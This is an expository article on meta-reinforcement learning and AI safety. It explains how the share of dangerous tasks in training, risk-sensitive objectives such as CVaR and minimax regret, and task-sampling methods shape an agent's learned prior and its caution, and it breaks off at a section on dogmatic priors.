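# Making trained agents cautious by choosing the tasks they are trained on

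## How training on many tasks gives an agent a prior

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which developers train one program on many different tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. The program starts each new task with expectations formed on its training tasks, and these determine how freely it experiments. For example, if unfamiliar switches mostly did something useful during training, flipping a new one is a good bet, but probably not if one in five wrecked everything. Developers can choose how often the training tasks include such dangerous switches, which may give them a way to make the program safer.

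An *agent* is a system that acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome by a standard the designer chose. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far, often by assigning a probability to each possible action. An *episode* is one run at a task, from start to finish. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, which means running it, measuring the reward and changing the policy to get more.

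The policy here is a neural network, in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. A network with *memory* also carries information from one step to the next. In a recurrent network, the older design, this memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. In a language model, it is the text accumulated in the context window.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot chef. Every customer's kitchen has its own layout. Training the robot from scratch in each one would take too long and might be dangerous, because a robot early in training acts more or less at random. So the manufacturer trains it beforehand on many kitchens, until it is good at finding its way around kitchens it has never seen. Each kitchen is a task, and the kitchens, together with how often the robot practises in each,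 make up the *task distribution*.

### One round of meta-training

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, described a simple training loop for this, and it is still in use:

1. The training program draws a task at random from the task distribution and does not tell the agent which one it drew.
2. The agent acts in that task for a fixed number of episodes, which together make up a *trial*. At each step the network receives the new observation along with its own last action and the reward that followed. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next.
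3. At the end of the trial the program wipes the memory and draws another task.
4. After a batch of trials, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the total reward over a whole trial goes up.

One test problem was a maze with a hidden target. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step, and the maze stayed the same for several episodes. The best plan is to search efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target in the later ones. The agent needed no extra reward for searching, because its training counted the rewards from all of these episodes.

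*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent trained with this method learns at two speeds. Its weights change once per trial or batch of trials, while its memory changes at every step. After training, the developers freeze the weights, so the agent can learn about a new kitchen only by updating its memory. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*.

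The method was first used on small recurrent networks, but it also works on language models. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained open models on five games, including Minesweeper, Hangman and Blackjack. Each trial had three episodes, and the full record of play stayed in the context window. They then tested the models on two new games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, where a model with 14 billion weights did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports gains of 11 to 19 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site, again without changing the weights at test time. Both projects were meant to make agents explore more. In the first, the reward was the number of times the agent completed the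 task, so a reckless success counted as much as a careful one.

The quantity that the loop pushes upward is an average over tasks:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for a task, P(θ) for the probability that the training program draws it, and V(π, θ) for the average total reward that the policy π collects in a trial of that task. The program estimates this sum by averaging the rewards from the tasks it draws, and the estimate is accurate if it draws enough of them.

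Which episodes count towards V matters a good deal for safety. Beck and colleagues point out that designers sometimes leave out the first few episodes of each trial so that the agent can explore freely, and that this leads to agents that take more risks. This is because smashing a plate in an uncounted episode does not lower V. A robot that has to behave safely from its first minute in a real kitchen needs to be trained with every episode counted.

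### Why the best policy acts on a posterior

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it has seen evidence. Its *posterior* is those probabilities after it has updated them on the evidence. Neither appears in the loop above, but *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a policy that maximizes J behaves as if it had both, with P(θ) as its prior.

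Suppose the agent has been in a task for a while and has a history *h* of actions, observations and rewards. Now take all the training trials in which exactly this history occurred. Tasks that often produce *h* are common among those trials, and tasks that hardly ever produce it are rare. The share of task θ among them is

$$P(\theta \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \times P(\text{observations and rewards in } h \mid \theta,\ \text{actions in } h)$$

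and this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. The agent's own choices drop out of it. They depended only on the history, never directly on θ, so they carry no extra information about which task this is.

So what an agent sees next after reaching *h* will, on average, match the tasks' predictions weighted by each task's posterior probability. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered", though nobody applied Bayes' rule to them. Drawing the task at random and hiding it was enough to produce this weighting.

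The policy uses the same weights in every task, so an adjustment that changes what it does after a history *h* changes it in every trial that contains *h*, whatever the task. The adjustment raises J only if it helps on average over those trials, which means averaging over tasks weighted by their posterior probability given *h*. If no adjustment can raise J, the policy therefore picks an action with the highest expected future reward under the posterior after every history it can reach. This is the *Bayes-optimal policy* for the prior P(θ), the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior.

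The argument has two limits. It describes the best possible policy, and Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds that policy. Histories that never come up in training contribute no term to J, so a policy can do anything after them and still score perfectly.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates Bayes-optimal exploration with a small grid where the agent must find a goal that could be in any of several cells. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order, ruling them out as it goes, and after finding the goal it heads directly there in every later episode. It gathers information only when doing so raises the reward it can expect in the time left. If its prior leads it to expect that an experiment would lower that reward, it will not run the experiment, so a designer who wants a cautious agent can try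 to give it such a prior.

For most interesting problems, nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly, because the agent would have to plan over everything it might come to believe as well as everything that might happen. Meta-training replaces this computation with a large number of sampled trials, which produce an approximation of the optimal policy.

### A coin of unknown bias

In the simplest useful example, the network only makes predictions and takes no actions. The training program picks a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and makes a coin that lands heads with that probability. It tosses the coin ten times. Before each toss, the network gives a probability of heads, and training adjusts the weights to make these predictions as good as possible on average over many coins.

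Before the first toss the best answer is 1/2, by symmetry. Suppose the first toss is heads. Coins that favour heads are now over-represented among the coins that could have produced this result. Over all the coins, the chance of one head is 1/2 and the chance of two heads in a row is 1/3 (the average of the squared bias), so the chance of a second head after a first is 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3. In general the best prediction is

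$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\text{heads so far} + 1}{\text{tosses so far} + 2}$$

A network that does well on this training has to come close to the formula, though it is never given the formula or the bias of any coin. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and then examined its memory. In theory, such a network needs to count heads and tails, and should end up in the same state after heads-then-tails as after tails-then-heads. When plotted in two dimensions, the memory states formed a lattice very similar to the predicted one. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with exact Bayesian agents on a wider set of small problems and found them nearly indistinguishable.

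A different bag of coins gives different predictions from the same evidence. If nine coins in ten are fair and one in ten has heads on both sides, the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.59 after a single head, compared with 0.67 for the uniform bag. After five heads and no tails, it is 0.89, compared with 0.86. A network trained on the second bag therefore reacts less to the first head but gives heads a higher probability after five. The designer can produce this difference by changing only the coins in the bag, keeping the network, its size and its training algorithm the same. This matters for safety because "heads" could stand for "this action does damage", and the choice of training tasks would then affect how readily an agent predicts damage.

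### Three priors that can come apart

In the coin example, the designer samples the training coins from the same distribution that the test coins come from, and the network learns that distribution as its prior. Outside such examples, the training distribution, the learned prior and the test distribution are different, and much of the difficulty comes from the differences between them.

The *training prior* is the distribution that the designer samples tasks from, written P(θ) in the objective. The designer controls it completely. Duan and colleagues were stating their intent when they wrote that it "reflects the prior that we would like to distill into the agent".

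The *implicit prior* is the prior that would best explain how the trained network behaves. It can differ from the training prior because real networks have limited size and training stops short of the optimum. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, found a way to measure it in simple cases. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tosses of coins with uniformly drawn biases. Then they had it generate long sequences of tosses without any starting tosses and recorded the share of heads in each. The shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the network had learned the uniform prior. When they instead started it with 32 tosses, 5 of them heads, the shares clustered where Bayes' rule predicts.

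They did this because a single prediction can't show which prior a network has. A network that gives 1/2 for the first toss may have a uniform prior, or it may treat every coin as certainly fair. These priors give different predictions only after the network has seen some tosses. Similarly, a short test of an agent can fail to show which prior it has, and the priors that remain possible may lead to very different behaviour later.

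Rare tasks are where a training prior and an implicit prior can differ most without anyone noticing. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose average training loss is within a small amount η of the ideal. Averaged over tasks in their training proportions, the extra prediction error is only of the order of η. But in a single task with prior probability *w*, the total error can reach the order of log(1/*w*) + η/*w*. If a task makes up one in a thousand training draws and η is 0.1 bits, the first term is about 10 and the second is 100. Some predictors reach this worst case, though typical ones may never come near it, and the result concerns prediction rather than action. Still, a designer would naturally make disasters rare in a realistic training mix, so a good average score is weak evidence of how the network handles them.

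The last of the three is the set of *deployment frequencies*, or how often each kind of task turns up when people use the agent. Nobody chooses these frequencies, and they are usually not well known. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) calls any chosen prior "at best an approximation" of where the agent will work. Its main result is about Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one possible world from its posterior and acts as if that world were real. Over *H* choices, using a wrong prior lowers expected reward by at most 2*H*²ε*B*, where ε measures the distance between the wrong prior and the true one, and *B* is the largest possible gap in average reward between the best and the worst action.

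With ten choices, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With a hundred choices, the formula gives a limit of 200, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway. The factor *B* is worrying for safety because a single catastrophic action makes it huge. The bound also fails for some agents that use a prior. Simchowitz and colleagues describe one that always takes a certain action if its prior gives any probability to a world where that action is best, so a tiny change in the prior can reverse what the agent does.

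All of this assumes that the real task was in the training mix. If it was an *out-of-distribution task*, meaning a kind that training left out, its prior probability is zero. No amount of evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. A real network will still act in that situation, but we can no longer use the theory to predict how.

A designer might also deliberately make the training prior differ from the deployment frequencies. For example, a kitchen robot could practise in far more kitchens with gas leaks than its customers will ever have. Ortega and colleagues suggested a related idea in 2019: an agent trained in an imperfect simulator should explore the real world cautiously, and changing the mix of tasks in response to the agent's performance could make it sensitive to risk. The agent carries its implicit prior into deployment, so it remains an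 open question whether a designer can choose a training prior that makes the agent safe under the deployment frequencies. More generally, Ortega and colleagues asked which property the tasks must have for an agent to gain a given capability, and they knew of no adequate formal language for answering this.

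## How the share of dangerous tasks in training sets the amount of caution

A task with two levers and 20 steps shows how a training prior controls caution. The agent knows that the first lever gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It has never pulled the second, which gives 1 per step in most tasks. But in a share *p* of tasks, pulling the second lever leads to a *trap*, a situation that an agent cannot leave and in which it can get little or no reward. In this example, it gets none for the rest of the task. The agent cannot tell whether the second lever is safe before pulling it, so it must rely on its prior, which the designer sets by choosing *p*. Assume for now that the agent is ideal, meaning that training has found the Bayes-optimal policy for this mix of tasks.

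### Where trying the lever stops being worthwhile

Staying with the known lever earns 20 × 0.5 = 10. Trying the other lever earns 20 if it is good and 0 if it is a trap, which averages 20(1 − *p*). This is more than 10 only if *p* is below 0.5, so behavior changes abruptly at that point. An agent trained with 49 percent traps pulls the other lever in every task, and one trained with 51 percent never pulls it. Waiting doesn't help, because the known lever gives no information about the other one.

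Now suppose the agent can let go of a bad lever after one step. It loses that step's reward and then gets 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 from the known lever. The expected reward from trying a new lever is 20(1 − *p*) + 9.5*p*, or 20 − 10.5*p*, which is more than the 10 from staying with the known lever until *p* reaches about 0.95. So an agent could train on tasks where 19 in 20 new levers are bad and still pull every new lever it meets. With *T* steps instead of 20, the threshold is *T*/(*T* + 1), so longer tasks make the agent less cautious. For a trap, the threshold is 0.5 however long the task lasts.

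This agent's caution depends mostly on the share of mistakes that it can't undo. This share is easy to get wrong in the usual training loop, where each trial has several episodes. If every new episode frees the agent from the trap, it loses one episode at most, and it will learn to treat traps more like duds.

In a third version, the new lever may again be a trap, but the agent has a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that it can ask to choose an action. The mentor knows whether the new lever is a trap, and asking reduces the reward by 1. Before that reduction, an agent that asks gets 20 from the new lever if it is good and 10 from the known lever if the new one is a trap. The expected reward from asking is therefore 20(1 − *p*) + 10*p* − 1, or 19 − 10*p*. This is better than trying the new lever at once when *p* is above 0.1, and better than using the known lever when *p* is below 0.9.

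| Share of traps | Try at once | Ask first | Known lever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 18.5 | 10 | try |
| 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 10 | ask |
| 0.7 | 6 | 12 | 10 | ask |
| 0.95 | 1 | 9.5 | 10 | known lever |

Asking is the best choice over a wide range of priors, so a designer who wants an agent that asks doesn't need to get the share of traps exactly right. The range narrows as the penalty for asking grows, and disappears when the penalty reaches 5. In the example, the mentor is never wrong and the penalty for asking is known. A later section covers the guarantees for less convenient cases.

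### More dangerous tasks or heavier penalties

Suppose a designer wants more caution than the realistic share of traps would produce. There are two obvious ways to get it. One is to sample the dangerous tasks *k* times as often, and the other is to keep the sampling as it is and multiply the rewards in those tasks by *k*. In both cases training pushes up the same quantity:

$$\sum_{\text{safe } \theta} P(\theta)\, V(\pi,\theta) \;+\; k \sum_{\text{dangerous } \theta} P(\theta)\, V(\pi,\theta)$$

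We can read *k* as multiplying P(θ), which is a change in frequency, or V(π, θ), which is a change in reward. The optimal policy is the same either way. (The first reading also requires dividing the probabilities by a constant so that they add up to 1, but this does not affect which policy is best.)

Suppose that one new lever in ten in the lever task is a trap and that *k* is 9. Sampling trap tasks nine times as often raises their share to one half. If we instead multiply the rewards in trap tasks by nine, the known lever earns 90 in total in those tasks and the trap still earns 0. Adding the same number to every policy's total in a task leaves their order unchanged, so we can subtract 80 from both totals. The known lever then earns 10, as before, and the trap loses 80. An agent that expects one trap in ten and loses 80 points in each therefore behaves just like an agent that expects traps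 half the time and earns nothing in them. Both are indifferent between the known lever and a new one, and with any *k* above 9 both stay with the known lever.

The two agents will make the same choices however long we watch them learn. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each task by the probability of the evidence, so the weights of the dangerous tasks keep the factor *k* after every history. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has a pessimistic belief about the world or a stronger dislike of harm. We would need other evidence, such as a prediction. If the developers had also trained both networks to predict what the lever will do, the first would predict a trap with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5.

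If people rely on the second agent's forecasts as well as its actions after deployment, they will badly overestimate the danger. An agent with an accurate prior and a heavy penalty doesn't have this problem, but someone has to choose the penalty.

The two methods also differ in practice, partly because meta-trained agents usually see their own rewards. If the known lever gives a reward of 4.5 a step instead of 0.5, the agent can tell from one pull that it is in a dangerous task, and it learns to be careful only when it sees that larger reward. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the factor to the score used for training and keep it out of what the agent observes.

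The second reason is that oversampling gives the network more data on dangerous tasks. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous and *k* is 100. With reweighted scores, the network still meets about one dangerous task per thousand trials, and that trial shifts the weights a hundred times as much as the others. With oversampling, it meets about 91. According to *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026), most earlier methods for protecting the worst-off tasks reweight the score but sample all tasks equally often, which leaves too little experience on the hard ones. The formula shows only that the ideal policies agree. A real network learns from the trials it gets, so oversampling should usually teach it more about danger.

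### When planning for the worst amounts to having a prior

A designer who does not trust any estimate of *p* might prefer the policy with the best worst case. Choosing a policy this way often still involves a prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent, called nature, picks the prior that is worst for the agent. The paper proves that the order of moves makes no difference if there are finitely many tasks, states and actions, the number of steps is fixed, the reward function is known, and the agent is free to randomize.

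The proof starts from the fact that a randomized policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic ones. Its expected reward is a sum of terms that each multiply a probability in the lottery by a probability in the prior, so the minimax theorem of game theory applies. It follows that the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward is also Bayes-optimal for some prior, which statisticians call the *least favourable* prior.

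In the lever task without a mentor, the agent gets the best worst-case result, 10, by never touching the new lever. Any *p* from 0.5 upwards is a least favourable prior, so the designer could get the same policy from ordinary meta-training on a mix with 60 percent traps, without a special worst-case algorithm. A mix with exactly 50 percent traps would not be safe, because trying the lever is then also Bayes-optimal and training might settle on either policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that, in general, the worst-case policy is a best reply to the least favourable prior, but that prior can have other best replies that are not worst-case policies.

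A more basic problem with scoring policies by their worst case appears if we add a third kind of task, in which both levers give 0 reward from the start. The worst case is then 0 whatever the agent does, so every policy scores the same and the agent has no reason to avoid traps. The usual fix is to score policies by *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent got in a task and the reward it could have got if it had known the task in advance. Every policy has 0 regret in a hopeless task, so these tasks no longer affect which policy scores best.

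But regret changes what the agent does. In the original lever task, staying with the known lever has a regret of 10 if the new one is good, and trying the new one has a regret of 10 if it is a trap. The lowest regret the agent can guarantee is 5, for example by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to try. An agent that uses the known lever for ten steps and then pulls the new one has the same guarantee, but it falls into every trap it meets. *Minimax regret* treats a missed opportunity as just as bad as a loss of the same size, so it leads to caution only if the reward penalises harm heavily enough. If a trap subtracts 80 from the reward, the least favourable prior falls to 0.1, and the agent that decides at random tries the new lever in one task in ten.

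The coin-tosser has the same regret in both kinds of task. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) calls such policies "equalising". They exist whenever the game has the same value no matter who moves first.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also computed least favourable priors for regret in small problems. For a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, the least favourable prior treated both machines alike, which gave the agent as little information as possible. A designer who trains for low regret should therefore not expect a prior full of disasters. In a test with 16 randomly generated tasks of five steps, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the policy that was Bayes-optimal when all the tasks were equally likely. In larger problems with infinitely many possible tasks, they could find only approximate solutions and the theorem no longer applied,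 but the minimax policy was still the most robust across six priors.

### Training on the worst few percent of tasks

An agent can be judged by its average result across tasks, by its result on the single worst task, or by a standard in between. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, covers this range. It is the average result over the worst fraction α of cases, so it equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) brought CVaR into meta-reinforcement learning by training the agent to maximize its average return over the fraction α of tasks in which it does worst.

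Suppose the share of traps, *p*, is less than α. For an agent that tries, traps make up *p*/α of the worst α fraction of tasks, so its average reward on those tasks is 20(1 − *p*/α). It should try only if *p* is below α/2, which is 0.1 when α is 0.2 and 0.005 when α is 0.01. The effect is the same as multiplying the share of traps by 1/α. More generally, CVaR equals the average reward under the harshest prior that raises no task's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. The designer limits how pessimistic this prior can be by choosing α.

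This version of CVaR is computed from each task's average return, so it protects against bad tasks but not against bad luck within a task. If an agent has the same small risk of disaster in every task, none of the tasks is especially bad, and lowering α would not make the agent more careful.

Greenberg and colleagues first tried the obvious algorithm, which runs the agent on a batch of tasks and trains it only on the fraction α on which it performs worst. In ordinary reinforcement learning, selecting single episodes this way can push the policy in the wrong direction, because changing the policy also changes how likely the bad episodes are. They proved that this error disappears when the algorithm selects tasks instead of episodes, because the agent doesn't influence which tasks the training program draws. However, with α at 0.05 the algorithm discards 95 percent of its data, and it failed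 to learn in any of the simulated running tasks they tried it on.

Their second algorithm, RoML, looks for the bad tasks instead of waiting for them to come up. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for sampling rare events:

1. The designer describes the tasks with a distribution that has an adjustable parameter, such as the average amount of rain.
2. The program draws a batch of tasks from this distribution and trains the agent on all of them.
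3. It picks out the tasks where the agent did worst, typically a fifth of the batch, and refits the parameter so that such tasks become more likely.
4. It corrects for its own oversampling when it estimates how bad the worst α of the original tasks are, so that the search stops at the tail that the designer asked for.

The set of bad tasks changes as the agent changes during training, so the program keeps adjusting which tasks it chooses. It can also draw a fixed share of each batch from the original distribution, so that the agent doesn't get worse at normal tasks.

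The clearest example of caution comes from a small navigation problem named after the bridge of Khazad-dûm in *The Lord of the Rings*. The agent has to reach a goal quickly, and the short route crosses a bridge over an abyss. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and an agent that falls off can't reach the goal in that episode. Each task is one level of rain, which the agent has to infer, and heavy rain is rare. VariBAD, the meta-learning method from the previous section, learned to use the bridge and occasionally fell. With α at 0.01, both CVaR algorithms learned to take the long way round, RoML much faster than the wasteful version. RoML's average return was competitive with VariBAD's.

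In this experiment, the sampler concentrated on rainy tasks during the first half of training. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bridge, rain no longer affected its returns, and the sampler gradually returned to the original mix of tasks. This caused no problems here, but a network that trains for long enough on a mix with few dangerous tasks could in principle unlearn its avoidance of the bridge.

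RoML's larger tests used simulated robots whose weight, body shape or target speed varied between tasks, with α at 0.05. The team added it to VariBAD in 12 environments and to PEARL, another meta-learning method, in six of them. The CVaR return was higher in all 18 comparisons, and the plain average was higher in five. These are some of the results with VariBAD:

| Environment | Worst 5% of tasks, before | Worst 5%, with RoML | All tasks, before | All tasks, with RoML |
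|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, varying mass | 1072 | 1259 | 1558 | 1581 |
| Cheetah, varying speed | −202 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| Humanoid, varying mass | 1283 | 1378 | 1645 | 1580 |
| Ant, varying body | 1365 | 1368 | 1476 | 1472 |

Some of the 18 gains are too small to mean much, such as PEARL's rise from 1140 to 1141 on one cheetah task. More importantly, a heavy robot is hard to move but not dangerous. RoML's humanoid coped with extra weight by leaning forward and letting gravity help, a skill that has little to do with caution. The bridge experiment is the only one of these in which an agent gives up a faster option because it might end badly.

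The method used to find dangerous tasks also matters. Greenberg and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy method with a simple sampler that stored the worst of the first 100 tasks and kept drawing from those. On one cheetah problem, the return in the worst 5 percent of tasks was 1340, compared with 1697 for RoML and 1536 for VariBAD with no oversampling. So a designer who picks a list of dangerous tasks early and repeats it may do worse than one who doesn't oversample. RoML needs a known task distribution and a description in which similar tasks have similar parameters. If that description allows only one peak, the sampler can't concentrate on two unrelated kinds of danger. It also can't find a danger that the description leaves out.

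### Predicting which tasks will go badly

Finding bad tasks by running the agent in them takes a lot of computation, and outside a simulator it could be dangerous. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a second, small network to predict the agent's loss on a task from its results in earlier batches. The program draws a large pool of candidate tasks, scores each by its predicted loss plus a bonus for uncertainty, and runs the agent only in the highest-scoring ones. This approximates CVaR training without running the agent in every candidate. The uncertainty bonus seems particularly useful for safety, because it favors kinds of task where nobody yet knows how the agent will behave.

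These predictions are always slightly out of date. The small network learns how well the current policy performs, but the chosen tasks will train the next one, and a task that was hard before an update may be easy after it. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this lag adds an error proportional to the size of the update. The paper's predictor uses the latest batch of results to forecast losses one update ahead. On a simulated walking robot with varying target speeds, the average return over the worst tenth of tasks was −1.5, compared with −27.9 for the earlier predictor and −34.2 for ordinary sampling. The new predictor added 8 percent to the running time.

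The comparison also included an older method, which runs extra tasks and trains on the worse half. In a lunar landing simulation with varying engine strength, it scored 96.8 in the worst tenth of tasks, while ordinary sampling scored 185.5 and the new method scored 265.8. A method designed to protect the worst cases can apparently make them worse if it is unstable, so it needs to be tested against ordinary sampling each time it is used.

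Corrado and colleagues avoid such instability by limiting how far the sampling may move from a base distribution. Their method, DRATS, measures each task's *return gap*, the difference between a target return and what the agent now achieves, and samples tasks in proportion to

$$\exp(\eta \times \text{return gap})$$

When η is 0, all tasks are equally likely, and as η grows, the sampling concentrates on the task with the largest gap. If the gaps are 0.9 and 0.1 and η is 2, the first task comes up about five times as often as the second. The program also keeps every task above a minimum frequency, because it can't estimate the gap for a task it hardly ever samples. This improved the worst-task return on standard collections of 10 and 50 robot tasks.

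However, DRATS gives its agent the identity of the task. The agent has nothing to infer and no reason to hesitate, so extra practice makes it better at hard tasks without making it more careful in uncertain ones. The sampling produces caution only if the agent has to act before it knows whether the task is dangerous. The same method can also serve either faster learning or worst-case protection, depending on the task difficulty it targets. When Wen and colleagues used their predictor to train a language model with four billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, they set it to choose puzzles of medium difficulty. Accuracy on the harder puzzles rose to 55.7 percent, from 51.1 percent with uniform sampling.

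*Unsupervised environment design* generates training environments automatically, often by looking for those where the agent's regret is highest. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents, as a step towards robustness in high-risk settings, a version that provably converges when the environment generator's objective is the exact opposite of the agent's. The method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to the problem of agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. Neither paper gives direct evidence of cautious exploration. Given what minimax regret does in the lever task, I would not expect this kind of training to produce caution unless the reward counts harm heavily.

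### What a deliberately wrong prior costs

Oversampling danger gives the agent a prior that the designer knows to be false. The price is the reward that the agent gives up compared with one trained on the true frequencies. Suppose the designer trains with 60 percent traps, so that the agent stays with the known lever, or asks if it has a mentor. The table shows how much it loses per task for different true shares of traps:

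| True share of traps | Loss without a mentor | Loss with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 |

When traps are rare, the pessimistic agent gives up almost half of the possible reward without a mentor, but with one it loses at most the reward deducted for an unnecessary question. This is a good reason to combine a pessimistic training mix with a way to get help that takes away little reward. Training with too few traps also loses a lot of reward. An agent trained with 10 percent traps and deployed where 90 percent are traps earns 2 instead of 10, and it may also cause harm that the reward doesn't measure.

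A Bayes-optimal agent loses at most 2ε*R*, where ε is the largest difference in the probability that the two priors give to any set of tasks, and total reward in a trial lies between 0 and *R*. Switching from one prior to the other changes the average reward of any policy by at most ε*R*, so the wrong policy can look better than it is by up to ε*R*, and the right one can look worse by up to ε*R*. If the designer trains with 55 percent traps and the true share is 40 percent, ε is 0.15 and the limit is 6, while the actual loss is 2.

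Agents that use their prior in cruder ways can lose more. For Thompson sampling, the bound from Simchowitz and colleagues in the previous section allows a loss of up to 2*H*²ε*B*. One factor of *H* arises because a wrong prior can change the agent's action at any of the *H* steps, and the other because a changed action can lead to worse results in all the remaining steps. For algorithms that base each choice on *n* samples from the posterior instead of one, the bound is *n* times as large. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss grows with *nH*²ε, so no bound that covers every case can be much better. Their construction needs far more actions than steps, and typical losses may be much smaller.

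One of their simulations shows how a wrong prior affects exploration. There were 16 possible tasks and 20 actions, and four of the tasks made up 90 percent of cases. Thompson sampling with the correct prior began with one of the four actions that were best in the common tasks, while with a uniform prior it spread its first choice over 16 actions. The other four actions gave little reward but revealed which task the agent was facing. Thompson sampling never chose them with either prior, because none of them was the best action in any task. An algorithm that looked one step ahead chose them first and got much more reward. Asking a mentor is an action of this kind, so an agent that can't plan to gain information won't learn to ask, however well the designer chooses the prior.

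Thompson sampling also handles traps badly. When 60 percent of levers are traps, at each step it has a 0.4 probability of sampling the hypothesis that the lever is good, and it pulls the lever whenever it does. The chance that it leaves the lever alone for all 20 steps is about 1 in 27,000, while the Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior never pulls it. A cautious prior produces a cautious agent only if the agent uses that prior to plan, and whether a trained network does so is an empirical question.

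Sometimes the designer wants the true prior but has to estimate it from a limited number of earlier tasks. *Prior widening* allows for error by making the estimated prior more spread out than the data suggest. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) credits the idea to earlier work on pricing by Bastani and colleagues and extends it to tasks with several steps. The agent learns a bell-shaped prior over the values of actions and uses it for Thompson sampling. If the designer already knows how spread out the true prior is, the learned prior starts to beat a generic one after roughly *H*² tasks, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. If the agent also has to estimate the spread, and therefore widens it, this takes roughly *N*²*H*² tasks, where *N* is the number of episodes in each task. For ten steps and 20 episodes, the number of tasks rises from about 100 to about 40,000,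 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In a simulated recommendation system, the agent performed almost as well as one that knew the true prior.

Widening the prior protects against overconfidence in both directions, but it does not necessarily make the agent more cautious. A wider prior gives more weight to very good outcomes as well as very bad ones, and Thompson sampling responds by experimenting more. In the lever example, the designer's uncertainty about *p* would not change the agent's behavior. If half the training worlds have no traps and half have a trap rate of 60 percent, the average is 30 percent, and an agent that meets one new lever in each task acts on that average. This is why no single fixed prior can reproduce an aversion to unknown probabilities, which a later section covers.

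In practice, training on a harsher mix doesn't always lower average performance. RoML raised the average return in five of its 18 comparisons. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and the two versions that trained on worst-case mixes of partners came first and second in average performance as well. The suggested explanation is that a shifting mix of hard cases works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. This is plausible for networks that are still far from optimal, but a harsher mix can't raise the average performance of an ideal agent, since by definition no policy has a higher average than the one that is Bayes-optimal for the true frequencies.

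An agent can correct a wrong prior only if it collects the evidence it needs. Simchowitz and colleagues mention the usual argument that in long tasks, if the prior gives the true world even a small probability, a "grain of truth", enough evidence will eventually lead the agent to the best policy. But with 60 percent traps in training, the lever agent gives the unknown lever a 0.4 probability of being good, and after a million steps with the known lever that probability is still 0.4, because the agent never tries the unknown one.

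## Dogmatic priors that hold an agent to one policy

A prior can keep an agent from testing any alternative to a whole policy, just as it kept the lever agent from trying the unknown lever. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for almost any policy there is a *dogmatic prior*. Under this prior, a Bayes-optimal agent is so confident that departing from the policy brings punishment that it never departs to find out.

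Their result concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Its *universal prior* favours simple worlds, roughly halving a world's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. AIXI updates these probabilities on everything it observes and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, so it is Bayes-optimal for that prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher average reward under the same prior, though another agent may get more reward in a particular world. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of an agent that learns perfectly from its evidence, so poor learning can't explain any bad behaviour it shows.

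### Building the prior

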